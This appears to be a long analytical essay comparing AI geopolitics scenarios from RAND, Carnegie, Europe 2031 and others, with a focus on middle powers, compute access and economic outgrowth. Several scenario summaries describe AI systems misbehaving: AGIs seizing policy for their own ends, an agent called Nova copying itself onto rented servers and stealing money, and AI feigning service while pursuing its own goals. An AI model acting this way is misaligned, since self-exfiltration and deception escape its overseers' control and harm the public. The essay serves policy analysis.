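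In Adopt for Advantage, Senegal has years to train those staff, and several suppliers want its business. This may well be the best of the four worlds for most Senegalese, even if AI achieves less. ASML would still make a great deal of money for the Netherlands, but it would matter less politically, because nobody could withhold an AI model that the Dutch badly needed.

ASML is most valuable to the Netherlands when the United States has the most to withhold, so it serves as insurance. Senegal has no equivalent, but it can take cheaper precautions, such as keeping its own copies of open models, which no foreign official can cut off. The copies would fall behind quickly in Chokepoint World, but an AI doctor that is two years out of date is still much better than none. Neither country has a say in how fast AI develops in any of these worlds, unless the Netherlands uses ASML to demand one.

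### RAND's eight futures

Carnegie's two variables don't distinguish peace from war, or a world in which humans control AI from one in which they don't. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) covers those possibilities. Its scenarios vary by who benefits and by how centralised AGI development is, from one developer leading to several racing closely. AGI may strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because something halts its development. The researchers revised the scenarios after testing them in 26 interviews with AI experts and geopolitical thinkers.

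| Future | Who develops AGI | Allies and third countries |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries; America gains most | Companies and labs in Europe and Japan build AGI too; allies gain power and help keep chips from rivals |
| Cold War 2 | America and China, about level | Both powers try to lock other countries into their own AGI |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and groups | Allied and hostile states get AGI, and so do non-state groups |
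| The Corked Bottle | A treaty restricts everyone | Countries accept limits and monitoring, while America and China cheat |
| The New '90s | America | Others are more than a year behind; America decides who gets access |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains most | China wins influence in poorer regions; America's alliances weaken |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies, which lose control | AGIs shape much of global policy for their own benefit |
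| Mushroom Cloud Computing | America leads until China takes drastic action | China may threaten to take Taiwan by force |

America comes out ahead in both the coalition of democracies and The New '90s, but allies have a real role only in the coalition. The difference comes from two assumptions that Pavel and colleagues change between the scenarios. In the coalition, AI doesn't favour attackers over defenders, so America can let the technology spread among its friends. America also can't keep chips from China without allied help. European regulators therefore write a joint approach with their American counterparts.

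In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so Washington takes direct control of development and opposes wide release. America also depends far less on foreign suppliers and can share access and benefits selectively, "from a position of control". A Dutch government would have little to bargain with, because the machines that protect it in Carnegie's worlds would be worth much less to a nearly self-sufficient America. In both futures, an ally's treatment depends on whether AI is dangerous to share and whether America needs what the ally makes, and very little on the ally's loyalty to Washington.

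In Pavel and colleagues' scenarios, the outcome of a small lead depends heavily on how much AGI costs. In Cold War 2, AGI remains so expensive that America and China crowd out other competitors. Other countries can choose either one as their supplier, but each wants the choice to be permanent. Disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea could also turn into war. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, and governments lose power to companies, criminals and political radicals. Senegal would have access to AGI but might not be able to keep its power grid running.

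The Corked Bottle describes a gloomier version of the treaties that MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose. An AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into restricting AGI and opening their datacentres to international monitoring. America and China sign, then continue some of the work in secret because the potential advantage is so large. Pavel and colleagues compare this to how nuclear-armed states tried to keep the weapons from others without agreeing to give up their own. A country that complied would be following rules that the two strongest signatories were breaking.

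In Authoritarian Advantage, China gets ahead mainly by using AGI throughout its economy and government. It then offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. A government in Dakar, for example, might gain a lot of computing power while its critics lose their freedom. America, struggling with unemployment and unrest, turns to protectionism. This strains relations with allies that trade heavily with China, which can lose out even if nobody attacks them or cuts off their AI.

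Mushroom Cloud Computing counts against Aschenbrenner's view that a long American lead is the best protection. In this scenario, the growing lead makes China fear that it will fall behind permanently, and it may threaten military action to take Taiwan. An American partner could therefore be at war before anyone has built AGI.

Pavel and colleagues also mention an outcome in which America and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world. They don't treat it as a separate future, because such gains tend to favour one side. That is reasonable in a report for American policymakers, who want to know whether they are ahead of China. But a table organised by which superpower wins makes it easy to miss that India and Brazil could lose ground to both.

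### Disagreements and odds

All three sets of scenarios treat access to chips as a major source of power, and no middle power decides the outcome in any of them. They differ on how long middle powers can influence it. Winter-Levy expects chokepoints to help in nearly every future, whereas Pavel and colleagues describe one in which America has largely stopped needing them. Easy copying gives poorer countries cheap AI in both Adopt for Advantage and The Wild Frontier, but in the first they have time to use it, while in the second it also brings chaos. This difference comes partly from the speed of progress and partly from different views of how dangerous widely available AI would be.

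American institutions and writers produced all three sets, and only Carnegie's advises other countries. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, also focuses on the leading powers, offering a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops.

None of the scenario sets is a forecast. Winter-Levy offers the matrix as a guide to the range of possibilities. Pavel and colleagues say their futures aren't predictions and chose them for the size of their impact rather than their likelihood. Sullivan and Feldman urge policymakers to think in probabilities but supply none. They want the US government to pick the world it considers most likely, test each policy there, and then ask which policies would do serious damage if the guess were wrong. They also want intelligence agencies to update the odds as evidence comes in.

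Other governments could use the same method, but a country like Senegal can only watch for signs of what the United States will decide. Sullivan and Feldman point out that American decisions, such as tightening or loosening export controls, can change which world comes about.

The link between speed and gap also affects how likely each world is. Suppose, using invented numbers that follow the link Winter-Levy describes, that fast progress has a 50 per cent chance, and that the gap has an 80 per cent chance of being large if progress is fast but only a 20 per cent chance if it is slow. Chokepoint World and Adopt for Advantage would then each have a 40 per cent chance, and the other two worlds 10 per cent each. Senegal would therefore have an 80 per cent chance of ending up in either its worst world or its best one. It would have to use the same small budget to pay for precautions against losing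 access to the best AI and for a plan to make good use of cheap AI.

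## How do scenarios written in Europe, Britain and Canada depict their own countries?

American scenarios mostly show other governments watching events unfold. European scenarios give their own governments a much larger role, and often show them handling it badly. In *Europe 2031* (2026), a story set in Brussels, Europe makes a series of sensible-sounding decisions and ends up choosing between American control, Chinese control and isolation. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is more hopeful. In one of its ten endings, the European Union becomes a third power in AI alongside the United States and China. But in both texts, the events that decide Europe's fate mostly happen in the United States and China.

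### How Europe loses in Europe 2031

*Europe 2031*, published in June 2026 by Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, follows two fictional friends. Caroline Dubois is a French trade official at the European Commission, and Christian Vogt is a German who runs an AI company in San Francisco. The seven authors include AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors. Between them, they have co-written national AI strategies for Germany and the Netherlands and invested in leading European AI companies.

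The *Europe 2031* website states that the project took no money from the AI industry, that *AI 2027* was a major inspiration, and that the storyline "is not meant to be a prediction". *Europe 2031* aims to shake Europe into action, so it is partly a scenario forecast and partly a strategy essay. A response published by the National University of Singapore calls it a "novella-manifesto".

The story up to June 2026 is real, apart from the two characters. In early 2025, European officials take a cheap and capable Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, as proof that Europe can catch up without enormous datacentres. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappoints that summer, many of them conclude that AI is a bubble. By June 2026, Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and America 80 per cent. Most European Commission staff can't use the best models on their work devices because the Commission considers American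 tools a data-protection risk.

The invented part begins in August 2026, when the German chancellor visits San Francisco and comes home convinced that Europe has misjudged AI. He, the French president and the Commission president agree that they must act at once. Their technical advisers want to free datacentre builders and chip suppliers from regulation, but the leaders follow their political advisers, who warn that voters dislike AI and that deregulation could bring down their governments.

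In September they promise that Europe will build its own frontier AI. They put €2 billion into a research non-profit and announce four more "Gigafactories", the EU's name for its planned large AI datacentres. They also back a law that would require critical public services to run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. Caroline writes a memo asking what Europe will do if its leading AI company, the fictional Helios, can't catch up. Her director calls the memo thoughtful, but it leads to no action.

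The plan first goes wrong in June 2027, when a Chinese company releases a model that lets anyone hack poorly defended software. Public agencies that switched early to European suppliers have the weakest defences and are the ones paying ransoms. America and China then restrict the open release of frontier models. The restrictions relieve officials in Brussels but also remove Europe's main alternative to buying from American companies.

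In May 2028 Washington demands that the Netherlands stop selling ASML's older chipmaking machines to China. The European Commission supports the Dutch, but several member states fear American retaliation. Japan and South Korea, which depend on American troops, decline to help. Washington threatens ASML with penalties under a rule that covers any foreign product made with American technology, and the Dutch give in without getting anything in return.

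By April 2029 compute is scarce, and America rations its best AI by country. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands can buy as much as they like, while Russia, China and Iran can buy none. Most of Europe is in a middle group of about 100 countries, which together may use at most 25 per cent of each American company's frontier capacity. European customers alone already use nearly that much, so sharing it fairly with the rest of the group would roughly halve their supply.

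An earlier draft of Europe 2031 set the cap at 15 per cent for about 30 countries. The later version changed the rule, but Europe's supply halves in both, so the halving looks more like a plot decision than the result of a calculation.

The EU considers retaliating with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it respond to countries that use trade to pressure it. The most painful option is to stop ASML from supplying and servicing chip factories in Arizona. The proposal fails to win a qualified majority because the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the Baltic states vote against it and Italy abstains. The Dutch already have unlimited access to American AI, and they would be risking it mainly for the benefit of their neighbours.

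This scene captures a real weakness, but the named countries couldn't have blocked the vote alone. They have about 28 per cent of the EU's population, and a blocking minority needs more than 35 per cent, so at least one other large country, or several small ones, must also have withheld support. The story treats Europe's division as almost inevitable, but the result might have been different if one or two governments had changed their minds.

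### What Europe loses

In one scenario, the American economy grows by 3.8 per cent in 2028 and Europe's by 1.6 per cent, although both have mostly the same AI models. American companies own the AI and collect the profits. American firms also adopt it faster and can reorganise in months, while European firms take years, partly because European employment law makes it hard to dismiss staff. A character named Caroline meets an old classmate who works three hours a day, leaves the rest to her AI agents and has taken up gardening.

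If that difference in growth lasted for three years, America's economy would gain about 7 per cent on Europe's, which would hurt Europe but not destroy the euro. In the scenario, the later collapse depends on government budgets. Money that used to go to European workers, whose wages governments can tax, now goes to American companies that route much of it through tax havens. Unemployment costs rise, and the AI boom pushes up interest rates worldwide. By September 2030, France spends more than 12 per cent of its budget on servicing its debt. By February 2031, people are moving savings out of Italian and Greek banks faster than the European Central Bank can replace the money.

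Each of these steps is plausible, but the last needs more explanation. The European Central Bank can create as many euros as it likes, so the limits on a rescue are legal and political. Juijn and colleagues write only that the bank "runs out of credible instruments", without saying whether the limit is legal or political. The broader warning, that a country can have access to AI and still struggle to pay for pensions, doesn't depend on the euro failing.

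Europe also loses its industry. In 2030 the leading American AI company, the fictional Atlas, wants factories to build robots in and offers to buy Germany's largest carmaker, which is close to bankruptcy and worth only €18 billion. Berlin blocks the sale, and within three days the White House puts very high tariffs on European cars. Three weeks later Germany accepts a 20 per cent stake in a "partnership" that Atlas controls. Christian and Caroline soon count eleven similar deals.

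The last loss is control over ASML. In March 2031 Washington demands a controlling vote over what the company makes and who may buy it. In return it offers investment, as well as cash payments to European citizens that might start at €100 a year and rise with America's AI profits. These texts rarely put a figure on what foreigners would receive. If Europe refuses, it will lose all access to American AI. China threatens to review its exports of rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign.

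Six European leaders fly to Washington without an agreed position. The American officials they meet wear earpieces connected to an AI that has spied on European cabinet discussions and knows about the leaders' illnesses and affairs. Caroline advises accepting the American offer, because if Europe chose neither side, others would decide for it. The story breaks off before the leaders choose, and the epilogue, set in 2034, doesn't reveal what they did.

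Chatham House warns about junior partners, and *Europe 2031* adds that a country can become one without deciding to align, just by buying the best product available each year.

### Would the proposed way out work?

The five recommendations in Europe 2031 rest on the idea that Europe should make itself indispensable instead of trying to be self-sufficient:

- Build tens of gigawatts of datacentres in Europe, with American companies as partners, on terms that keep the sites under European law and guarantee access to frontier AI.
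- Form a small coalition of countries that matter to the AI supply chain. The suggested members are the Netherlands, Germany, France, Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea.
- Copy Denmark's "flexicurity", which makes it easier for firms to let workers go but gives those workers generous income support and retraining.
- Concentrate on robots and industrial AI, and screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers.
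- Offer voters an attractive picture of life with AI, which the authors admit they haven't attempted.

In the epilogue Caroline says that Europe could have raised its share of world compute from 5 per cent to 15 or 20 per cent in five years. She also says that the world total was almost doubling every year. If it doubled exactly, it would grow 32-fold in five years, so Europe would need nearly 100 times its original compute just to reach 15 per cent. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, Europe instead goes from about 16 gigawatts behind America to more than 200 behind.

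Caroline proposes special zones where permits take three months instead of two years. She says American companies have the money and would pay almost anything to open a datacentre a month sooner. Washington would then hesitate to cut Europe off, because Europe could respond by shutting down datacentres that American companies badly needed.

The threat would work best during a shortage like the one in the story, when every chip matters. But Europe would control only the buildings and the electricity, and the American companies would still control the models. Whatever their contracts promised, the companies could withdraw their newest model from Europe, or Washington could order them to, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Hosting datacentres would therefore let Europe hurt America in a dispute, but it would not guarantee Europe access to the models.

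The story itself shows a similar problem with the coalition. Five of its eight proposed members (Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) are in the top group when America starts rationing. They would have the least reason to stand up for France and Germany, and Washington could keep them loyal by threatening to move them to a lower group. Japan and South Korea already refuse to help the Dutch in 2028. One reply is that a coalition formed in 2026, before anyone had privileges to lose, would stand a better chance. It also would not need 27 governments to agree, as the EU does.

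*Europe 2031* shows bad decisions leading to a bad result, but mostly just asserts that better decisions would have led to a different one. The draft had a few sentences of a second branch, "The Fight", in which the leaders give the grim speech their technical advisers wrote. The final version replaces it with Caroline's 2034 interview, in which she insists that Europe could have changed course, but also says she isn't sure any politician could have passed her measures and survived.

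The story contains a few hints that national choices matter. By 2030 the Nordic countries have built their own datacentres, which gives them something to negotiate with, and they form a separate group. Britain has managed the change much better than most of the EU. The story gives each case a sentence or two at most, and doesn't explain how these countries persuaded their voters or what America gave them in return.

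In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike objects that *Europe 2031* dramatises the mistake of ignoring a dangerous future that turns out to be real, but does not address the mistake of committing to one that never arrives. The scenario's recommendations are expensive and hard to reverse, and they depend on AI continuing to improve very fast. According to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, *Europe 2031* dismisses doubts about whether the technology will be profitable.

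The Parliament Magazine points out that the American order on Anthropic's models came two days after *Europe 2031* was published, though the scenario placed such restrictions in 2029. The order makes the danger of losing access more credible, but it is little evidence that lost access would eventually lead to the collapse of the euro.

### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

*The future of AI*, listed earlier under its other title, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, does include futures in which AI disappoints. Its five scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or many develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario starts in mid-2025 and splits into two endings. The companies are invented.

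| Scenario | Ending | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI reaches its technical limits | A bright winter | Has nearly caught up, and everyone can use cheap open models |
| Plateau | Decentralised mayhem | Suffers a wave of cyberattacks and creates an EU cyber police force |
| Big AI: a few American companies dominate | The agent economy | Has a competitive company of its own and can resist American pressure |
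| Big AI | Silicon blackmail | Loses American services and struggles to keep essential systems running |
| Diplomacy: an AI incident leads to cooperation | Licensed utopia | Joins a treaty that shares out money and decisions |
| Diplomacy | Unstable pause | Its researchers can't study the best models, and the superpowers start racing again |
| Arms race: America and China treat AI as a weapon | Hot war | Has no part in the war over Taiwan |
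| Arms race | Multipolar world | Oversees inspections and gains advanced AI |
| Take-off: AI improves itself | The cognitive revolution | Enters the period relying on foreign models; machines help govern an age of plenty |
| Take-off | Loss of control | Enters it in the same way; AI pursues its own goals while pretending to serve people |

In Plateau, Europe catches up mainly because the leading American and Chinese companies slow down. AI companies run out of good training data, investors lose interest in giant datacentres, and an American recession looms. Europe raises its spending after the 2025 Paris summit, and by the end of that year one country's top company almost matches the leaders. Later, developers learn to make models small enough to run on phones and laptops, and communities adapt them to their own languages.

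*Europe 2031* leaves out this future. If Europe had suspended its planning rules and spent heavily to build tens of gigawatts of datacentres, they would still be used, because demand for running AI keeps growing in Plateau. But if ordinary models were good enough for most purposes, threatening to shut down the datacentres would give Europe little influence over Washington. Carnegie's advice to middle powers, to prefer policies that work in several futures, deals with this risk better.

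Europe remains at risk even if it catches up. The scenario's two endings diverge in 2027, when the leading American company makes one last enormous training run. If it fails, investment collapses and people adapt to useful but limited AI. If it succeeds, a rival company releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a group of researchers removes its safeguards. Hackers then attack small businesses, shops and local governments. EU governments had seen little reason to restrict open models, because they needed them for public services.

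### When European choices matter

In Big AI, Europe argues over where to put its Gigafactories while three American companies pull ahead. The United States then restricts powerful open models, which Europe had hoped would free it from depending on American firms. In both endings Brussels refuses to back down. In the agent economy, the European company NimbusAI trains a competitive model on a new European cluster. Only one of the five big American firms leaves Europe, and customers who dislike American products have an alternative.

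In "Silicon Blackmail", American law stops cloud companies from hosting the training of large open models, even abroad. Europe responds with surprise audits and bigger fines, and two American firms suspend their services there. The three remaining firms threaten to leave unless the EU weakens its rules. An official says "Europe will not be blackmailed," and within weeks American companies begin pausing their services across the EU.

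Europe is equally defiant in both endings of *Europe 2031*, but defiance works only in the one where Europe has a good enough model of its own. This contrast is the closest the scenario comes to showing that earlier investment pays off. However, Washington also acts more harshly in the bad ending, so readers can't tell how much of the damage Europe could have prevented.

Europe has its greatest influence in the multipolar world. During the arms race, European companies are about nine months behind, and America, without warning the EU, stops European firms from selling chipmaking equipment to China. When the Commission president publicly hints that America has a secret AI project, Washington threatens to withdraw its AI products, and European leaders tone down their statements. Then China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear war, and the two superpowers agree to pause some military AI programmes,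 although neither can check what the other is doing.

The EU and several neutral countries offer to mediate, and a multinational group sends auditors to datacentres and chip factories. With each new crisis, America and China reluctantly give the inspectors more authority. The EU then argues that it can't inspect systems it doesn't understand, so it needs advanced AI too. The two superpowers agree, as long as they can oversee the EU's AI supply chain.

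Europe gets this role because the two sides distrust each other more than they distrust Europe. This is an original answer to its shortage of chips, and it fits states with a reputation for careful regulation. But Europe gets this chance only if China's president chooses a blockade. In the other ending he invades, and the superpowers bomb each other's datacentres without asking anyone to mediate.

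In Diplomacy, other countries get the best deal. An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams. The amount is small, but the incident frightens governments into cooperating. The EU devotes 35 per cent of its Gigafactories' compute to safety research. In the licensed utopia, dozens of countries later sign a treaty that lets companies build AI up to a fixed level of capability, which members can raise only by a supermajority vote.

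The licensed companies pay fees and a 25 per cent AI tax. The treaty shares out the money according to each country's population and development needs, so India or Nigeria might do well from it. This scenario specifies a tax rate and a formula, whereas the American-led coalitions and Plan A leave the amount and the method vague. But it gives no convincing reason for American companies and the US government to agree to these terms.

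The licensed utopia also depends on technical luck. Researchers invent a reliable lie detector for AI, and then a method for keeping new systems under control. In the unstable pause, AI systems stop reasoning in words that humans can read, and the United States won't share its models with foreign scientists. Europe makes the same compute pledge in both scenarios.

Europe has the least say in the Take-off scenario. The EU gives up on building its own AI champion, moves closer to China and concentrates on using Chinese open models responsibly. By 2027, AI systems do most of the research at the leading companies, whose staff no longer fully understand it. The result is either abundance or disaster, depending on whether those systems have been honest with their developers.

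### Britain and Canada

The British government published scenarios for AI in 2030 in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science varied how capable AI becomes, who owns it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries get on. The five scenarios are called "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints". They were meant for testing policies, and most of the names refer to what AI might do to society. In *Europe 2031*, published three years later, the main fear is that a foreign government will decide who may use AI.

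The two European texts give a bigger role to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which is left uninformed in *AI 2027*. *Europe 2031* includes a real event from April 2026, when the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Mythos model while no EU government had access to it. In *Diplomacy*, the institute coordinates safety research between countries and becomes the basis for a global institute in London.

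Britain appears to rely on expertise for influence because it doesn't control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain. A company or government may share a model with people who can find the model's faults, even if their country has few chips. But the developer can end the arrangement at any time, and Britain could do little to retaliate.

In spring 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, also held a scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Canadian officials have reason to see the problem differently from officials in Paris. In *Europe 2031* Canada can buy all the American AI it wants because it belongs to the Five Eyes, and in Diplomacy it hosts a summit with Britain. Canada's access to American AI depends on staying close to Washington, so it might put that access at risk by joining a European coalition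 meant to secure access to AI.

### How these texts differ from American ones

European authors describe divisions among European countries that most American texts leave out. *AI 2027* mentions "European leaders" who hold summits and make demands, while in *Europe 2031* Poland fears Russia, Spain needs Chinese loans and France wants to refuse both superpowers. These divisions help explain why Europe has so little influence in these stories despite its large economy.

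European governments also make many more decisions in the European texts than in the American ones, including whom to buy from, what to regulate and when to retaliate. But the American texts show more clearly that a decision changes the outcome. In *AI 2027*, whether the world survives depends on whether two members of an American committee change their votes. In the European texts, most turning points are American training runs, Chinese military decisions or scientific discoveries.

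People who write scenarios for European officials may be right that Europe has little influence, but they also have a reason to make its choices look important, because they want those officials to act. Juijn and colleagues reconcile Europe's weakness with the importance of its choices by blaming its decline on its own mistakes, which implies that it once had the power to avoid them.

A better test would keep American policy and the speed of AI progress the same and change only what Europe's leaders decided in August 2026. The unwritten branch of *Europe 2031* could have done this. It would have had to show whether the governments that passed the harsh package survived the next election, and whether Washington still rationed its AI when a fifth of the world's chips were in Europe.

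## Why do some authors expect other states to become dependent or irrelevant?

In the European scenarios, much of Europe's decline results from European decisions. According to three other arguments, countries without a leading AI company could lose ground even if their governments made few mistakes. In the first, the leading country's economy outgrows all others. In the second, a superpower wins the AI race and can do what it likes to other countries. In the third, AI works well for the country that makes it, but other governments can neither tax nor regulate its makers.

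These arguments predict different kinds of loss. A country is militarily subordinate if another can force it to obey. It is economically dependent if it can't keep up its standard of living without something that another country could withhold. It has lost influence if it can no longer affect what more powerful countries do. A country can suffer one of these losses without the others. Luxembourg, for example, has little influence but is rich and safe. North Korea is very hard to coerce, even though it is poor.

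### The arithmetic of outgrowth

In a post on how middle powers could avoid being left behind, the research group Forethought imagines that American companies build superintelligence and the United States ends up producing 99 per cent of world GDP. The figure is an example, not an estimate. The United States now produces about a quarter of the world's output, but a country whose economy grew fast enough relative to the others could reach 99 per cent within a few decades, or much sooner.

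Suppose the leader starts with 26 per cent of world output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while all other countries grow by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to theirs then rises by about 26 per cent a year, since 1.30 divided by 1.03 is about 1.26. Its share of world output passes 50 per cent after about four and a half years and 99 per cent after about 24. The table adds two variations, and all the growth rates are invented.

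| Leader's growth per year | Others' growth per year | Years until the leader has half | Years until it has 99% | Others' output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.5 | 24 | 2 times the starting level |
| 100% | 3% | 1.6 | 8.5 | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 15% | 8.5 | 46 | About 620 times |

In every row, the other countries end up richer than they began. In the top row, their share of world output falls from 74 per cent to 1 per cent, but their output doubles, so average income would also double if their populations stayed the same size. No economy could be expected to grow for 46 years as it does in the bottom row, but that row shows how a country's share of world output can shrink to almost nothing while its people become extremely rich.

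A smaller share of world income can hurt people even if their own income rises. With twice the income, a family in Lisbon could buy more food, clothes and medicine. But if it wanted a house by the sea, it might have to bid against Americans whose incomes had risen more than 500-fold. The same goes for anything else in limited supply, such as minerals, top scientists or shares in the leading AI company.

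### Why growth rates might diverge

The table assumes that the leader grows much faster than everyone else, which is the point in dispute. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, gives a reason to expect this. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and large economies haven't grown faster just because they were large, because a country can't use extra output to make extra adults. With AGI and capable robots, it could use output to make more workers, who would produce more output and so allow still more workers to be made. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger.

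Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic growth curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate equals k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Taken literally, the formula makes output infinite on a particular date, so it can only describe a limited period.

A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming even if both countries followed the same growth path. Suppose one economy is 50 per cent bigger than another and both grow at 3 per cent a year. The larger economy is then 14 years ahead. If it keeps that 14-year lead while growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, the lead becomes seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the other and makes up more than 99 per cent of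 their combined output.

Because the leader in this example hasn't attacked anyone or broken a treaty, Davidson considers outgrowth a possible peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage, though he sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. He calls the work speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

### Trade, copying and bottlenecks

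The example above leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. America has about 25 per cent of world output, so the countries that produce the other 75 per cent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He thinks a lead in AI might get America that far. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 per cent to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of America's output to everyone else's, now about 1 to 3, also rose eightfold, it would become 8 to 3, giving America about 73 per cent of the total. This is thin evidence, because it is a single case that took four centuries, and a country that starts with 1 per cent of world output has much more room to grow in this way than one that starts with a quarter.

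America and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the most likely form of outgrowth is that they extend today's export controls on AI chips and leave authoritarian countries behind. Allies would then be on the winning side, but perhaps only temporarily. He imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 outgrow their 25 partners.

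Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or that AI might help its members make promises they couldn't break. Allies would be wise to get those promises early, because America could eventually outgrow them too. If the bloc had 55 per cent of world output, America's 25 per cent would be 45 per cent of the bloc's total, so America wouldn't need to gain much more before it could do so.

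Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output to a third. But an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months, and the leader could avoid most of it by reducing trade gradually. Losing trade would therefore delay outgrowth but does not rule it out.

Davidson takes copying more seriously, because copying a technology has usually been easier than inventing one. Japan and China grew much faster than America while catching up. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, since most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. An American AI might show German workers how to turn a car plant into a robot factory. The robots would then build more robots in Germany, and the German government could tax the business.

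To leave Germany behind, the US government would have to forbid many of these sales, even though they would make Americans richer. Davidson doubts that the government is united enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He can imagine such a ban if a small group seized power in Washington. He is also unsure whether other countries could copy quickly enough to avoid being left behind.

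In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one of *AI 2027*'s authors argues that copying the leader's products would be far too slow a way for other states to keep up. Human engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it. If the leader were progressing 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete by then. He expects spies wouldn't help much either, because AI systems would be doing the secret research and no human would know the details.

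Davidson answered that German engineers would have AI too, either an American model or a Chinese one six months behind. But he conceded that if progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Germany might then fail to catch up using Chinese AI. It would have a better chance if American companies competed to sell it their newest models, so much of the disagreement is about whether Germany would have access to them.

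It also depends on how quickly factories and robots can multiply. Davidson expects AI software to stop improving so rapidly at some point, which would let Germany get AI about as good as America's, but the leader could own most of the physical economy by then. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's machines and buildings and has six months before others catch up, during which their own stock doesn't grow. If the leader's stock doubles once a year, its share rises to 32 per cent. If it doubles every month, the share reaches 96 per cent. Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, but later decided that the period after AI has improved itself further is more relevant, and faster doubling is more plausible then.

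His critic added that factories on German soil might not benefit Germany much. Europeans once built mines, plantations and railways across Africa, the Americas and India, and the local people didn't get most of the power or the profits. Davidson found the comparison chilling. But Germany, unlike the colonies, can set its own taxes, so its share of the gains would be fairly safe for as long as no one could force it to give up that right.

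Other sceptics doubt that growth would accelerate so much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports their argument that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they reach everyday use. These bottlenecks might slow the leader and give others time, but *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, shows that they could also have the opposite effect.

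Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. Better AI leads the leader to use AI more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Meanwhile the follower copies the technology and gradually adopts it. When hardware is plentiful and AI can't improve itself without this outside help, the lead grows if:

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

Here β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close without this feedback. Suppose these rates are 15 per cent a year for technology and 20 per cent for use, which gives a product of 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is below 0.03, so the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead keeps growing. A fairly small change in the feedback can determine whether a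 follower catches up or falls behind permanently.

A shortage of chips and datacentres limits both blocs at first. But the leader has more income, so it can build more chips and datacentres, gain more experience and improve its AI further. Sytsma finds that if the leader reinvests enough, the shortage ends up protecting its lead. Slow investment in the wider economy delays this process but doesn't stop it.

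Nobody knows the real values of β and ρ, and Sytsma says there is no precedent from which to estimate them. He runs thousands of simulations with values from 0 to 1, which show what could happen but not how likely it is. He also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that no one loses control of it. His most useful result for governments is that a follower that acts while the gap is small can delay or avoid dominance that comes from use and reinvestment, whereas self-improving AI is much harder to counter once it is under way. His model has only two blocs, so a country such as Mexico would share the fate of its bloc.

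### Betting on a superpower

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which Alex Amadori and colleagues published in December 2025, is about conquest and survival, whereas Davidson's argument is mainly about income. It assumes that governments fail to agree on any way to prevent dangerous AI. AI systems then take over the main tasks of AI research. From that point, a country's strength in every important field depends on how good its best AI is at improving AI, and the country can turn that ability into overwhelming military power.

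Under these assumptions, the leader's advantage keeps growing and coming second means total defeat, so America and China race, and the outcome depends on what goes wrong first.

| Branch | How it comes about | What happens to a middle power |
|---|---|---|
| One superpower wins | It gets overwhelming AI first and keeps control of it | It is at the winner's mercy, even as an ally |
| War | The losing side sees defeat coming and attacks the leader's AI programme | It can't prevent the war and may suffer heavily |
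| Loss of control | A superpower builds AI that it can't control | Its people face extinction or permanent loss of power, like everyone else |
| Weaker AI | Progress levels off before AI can decide a war between superpowers | It avoids these dangers but may lose bargaining power as foreign companies automate its economy |

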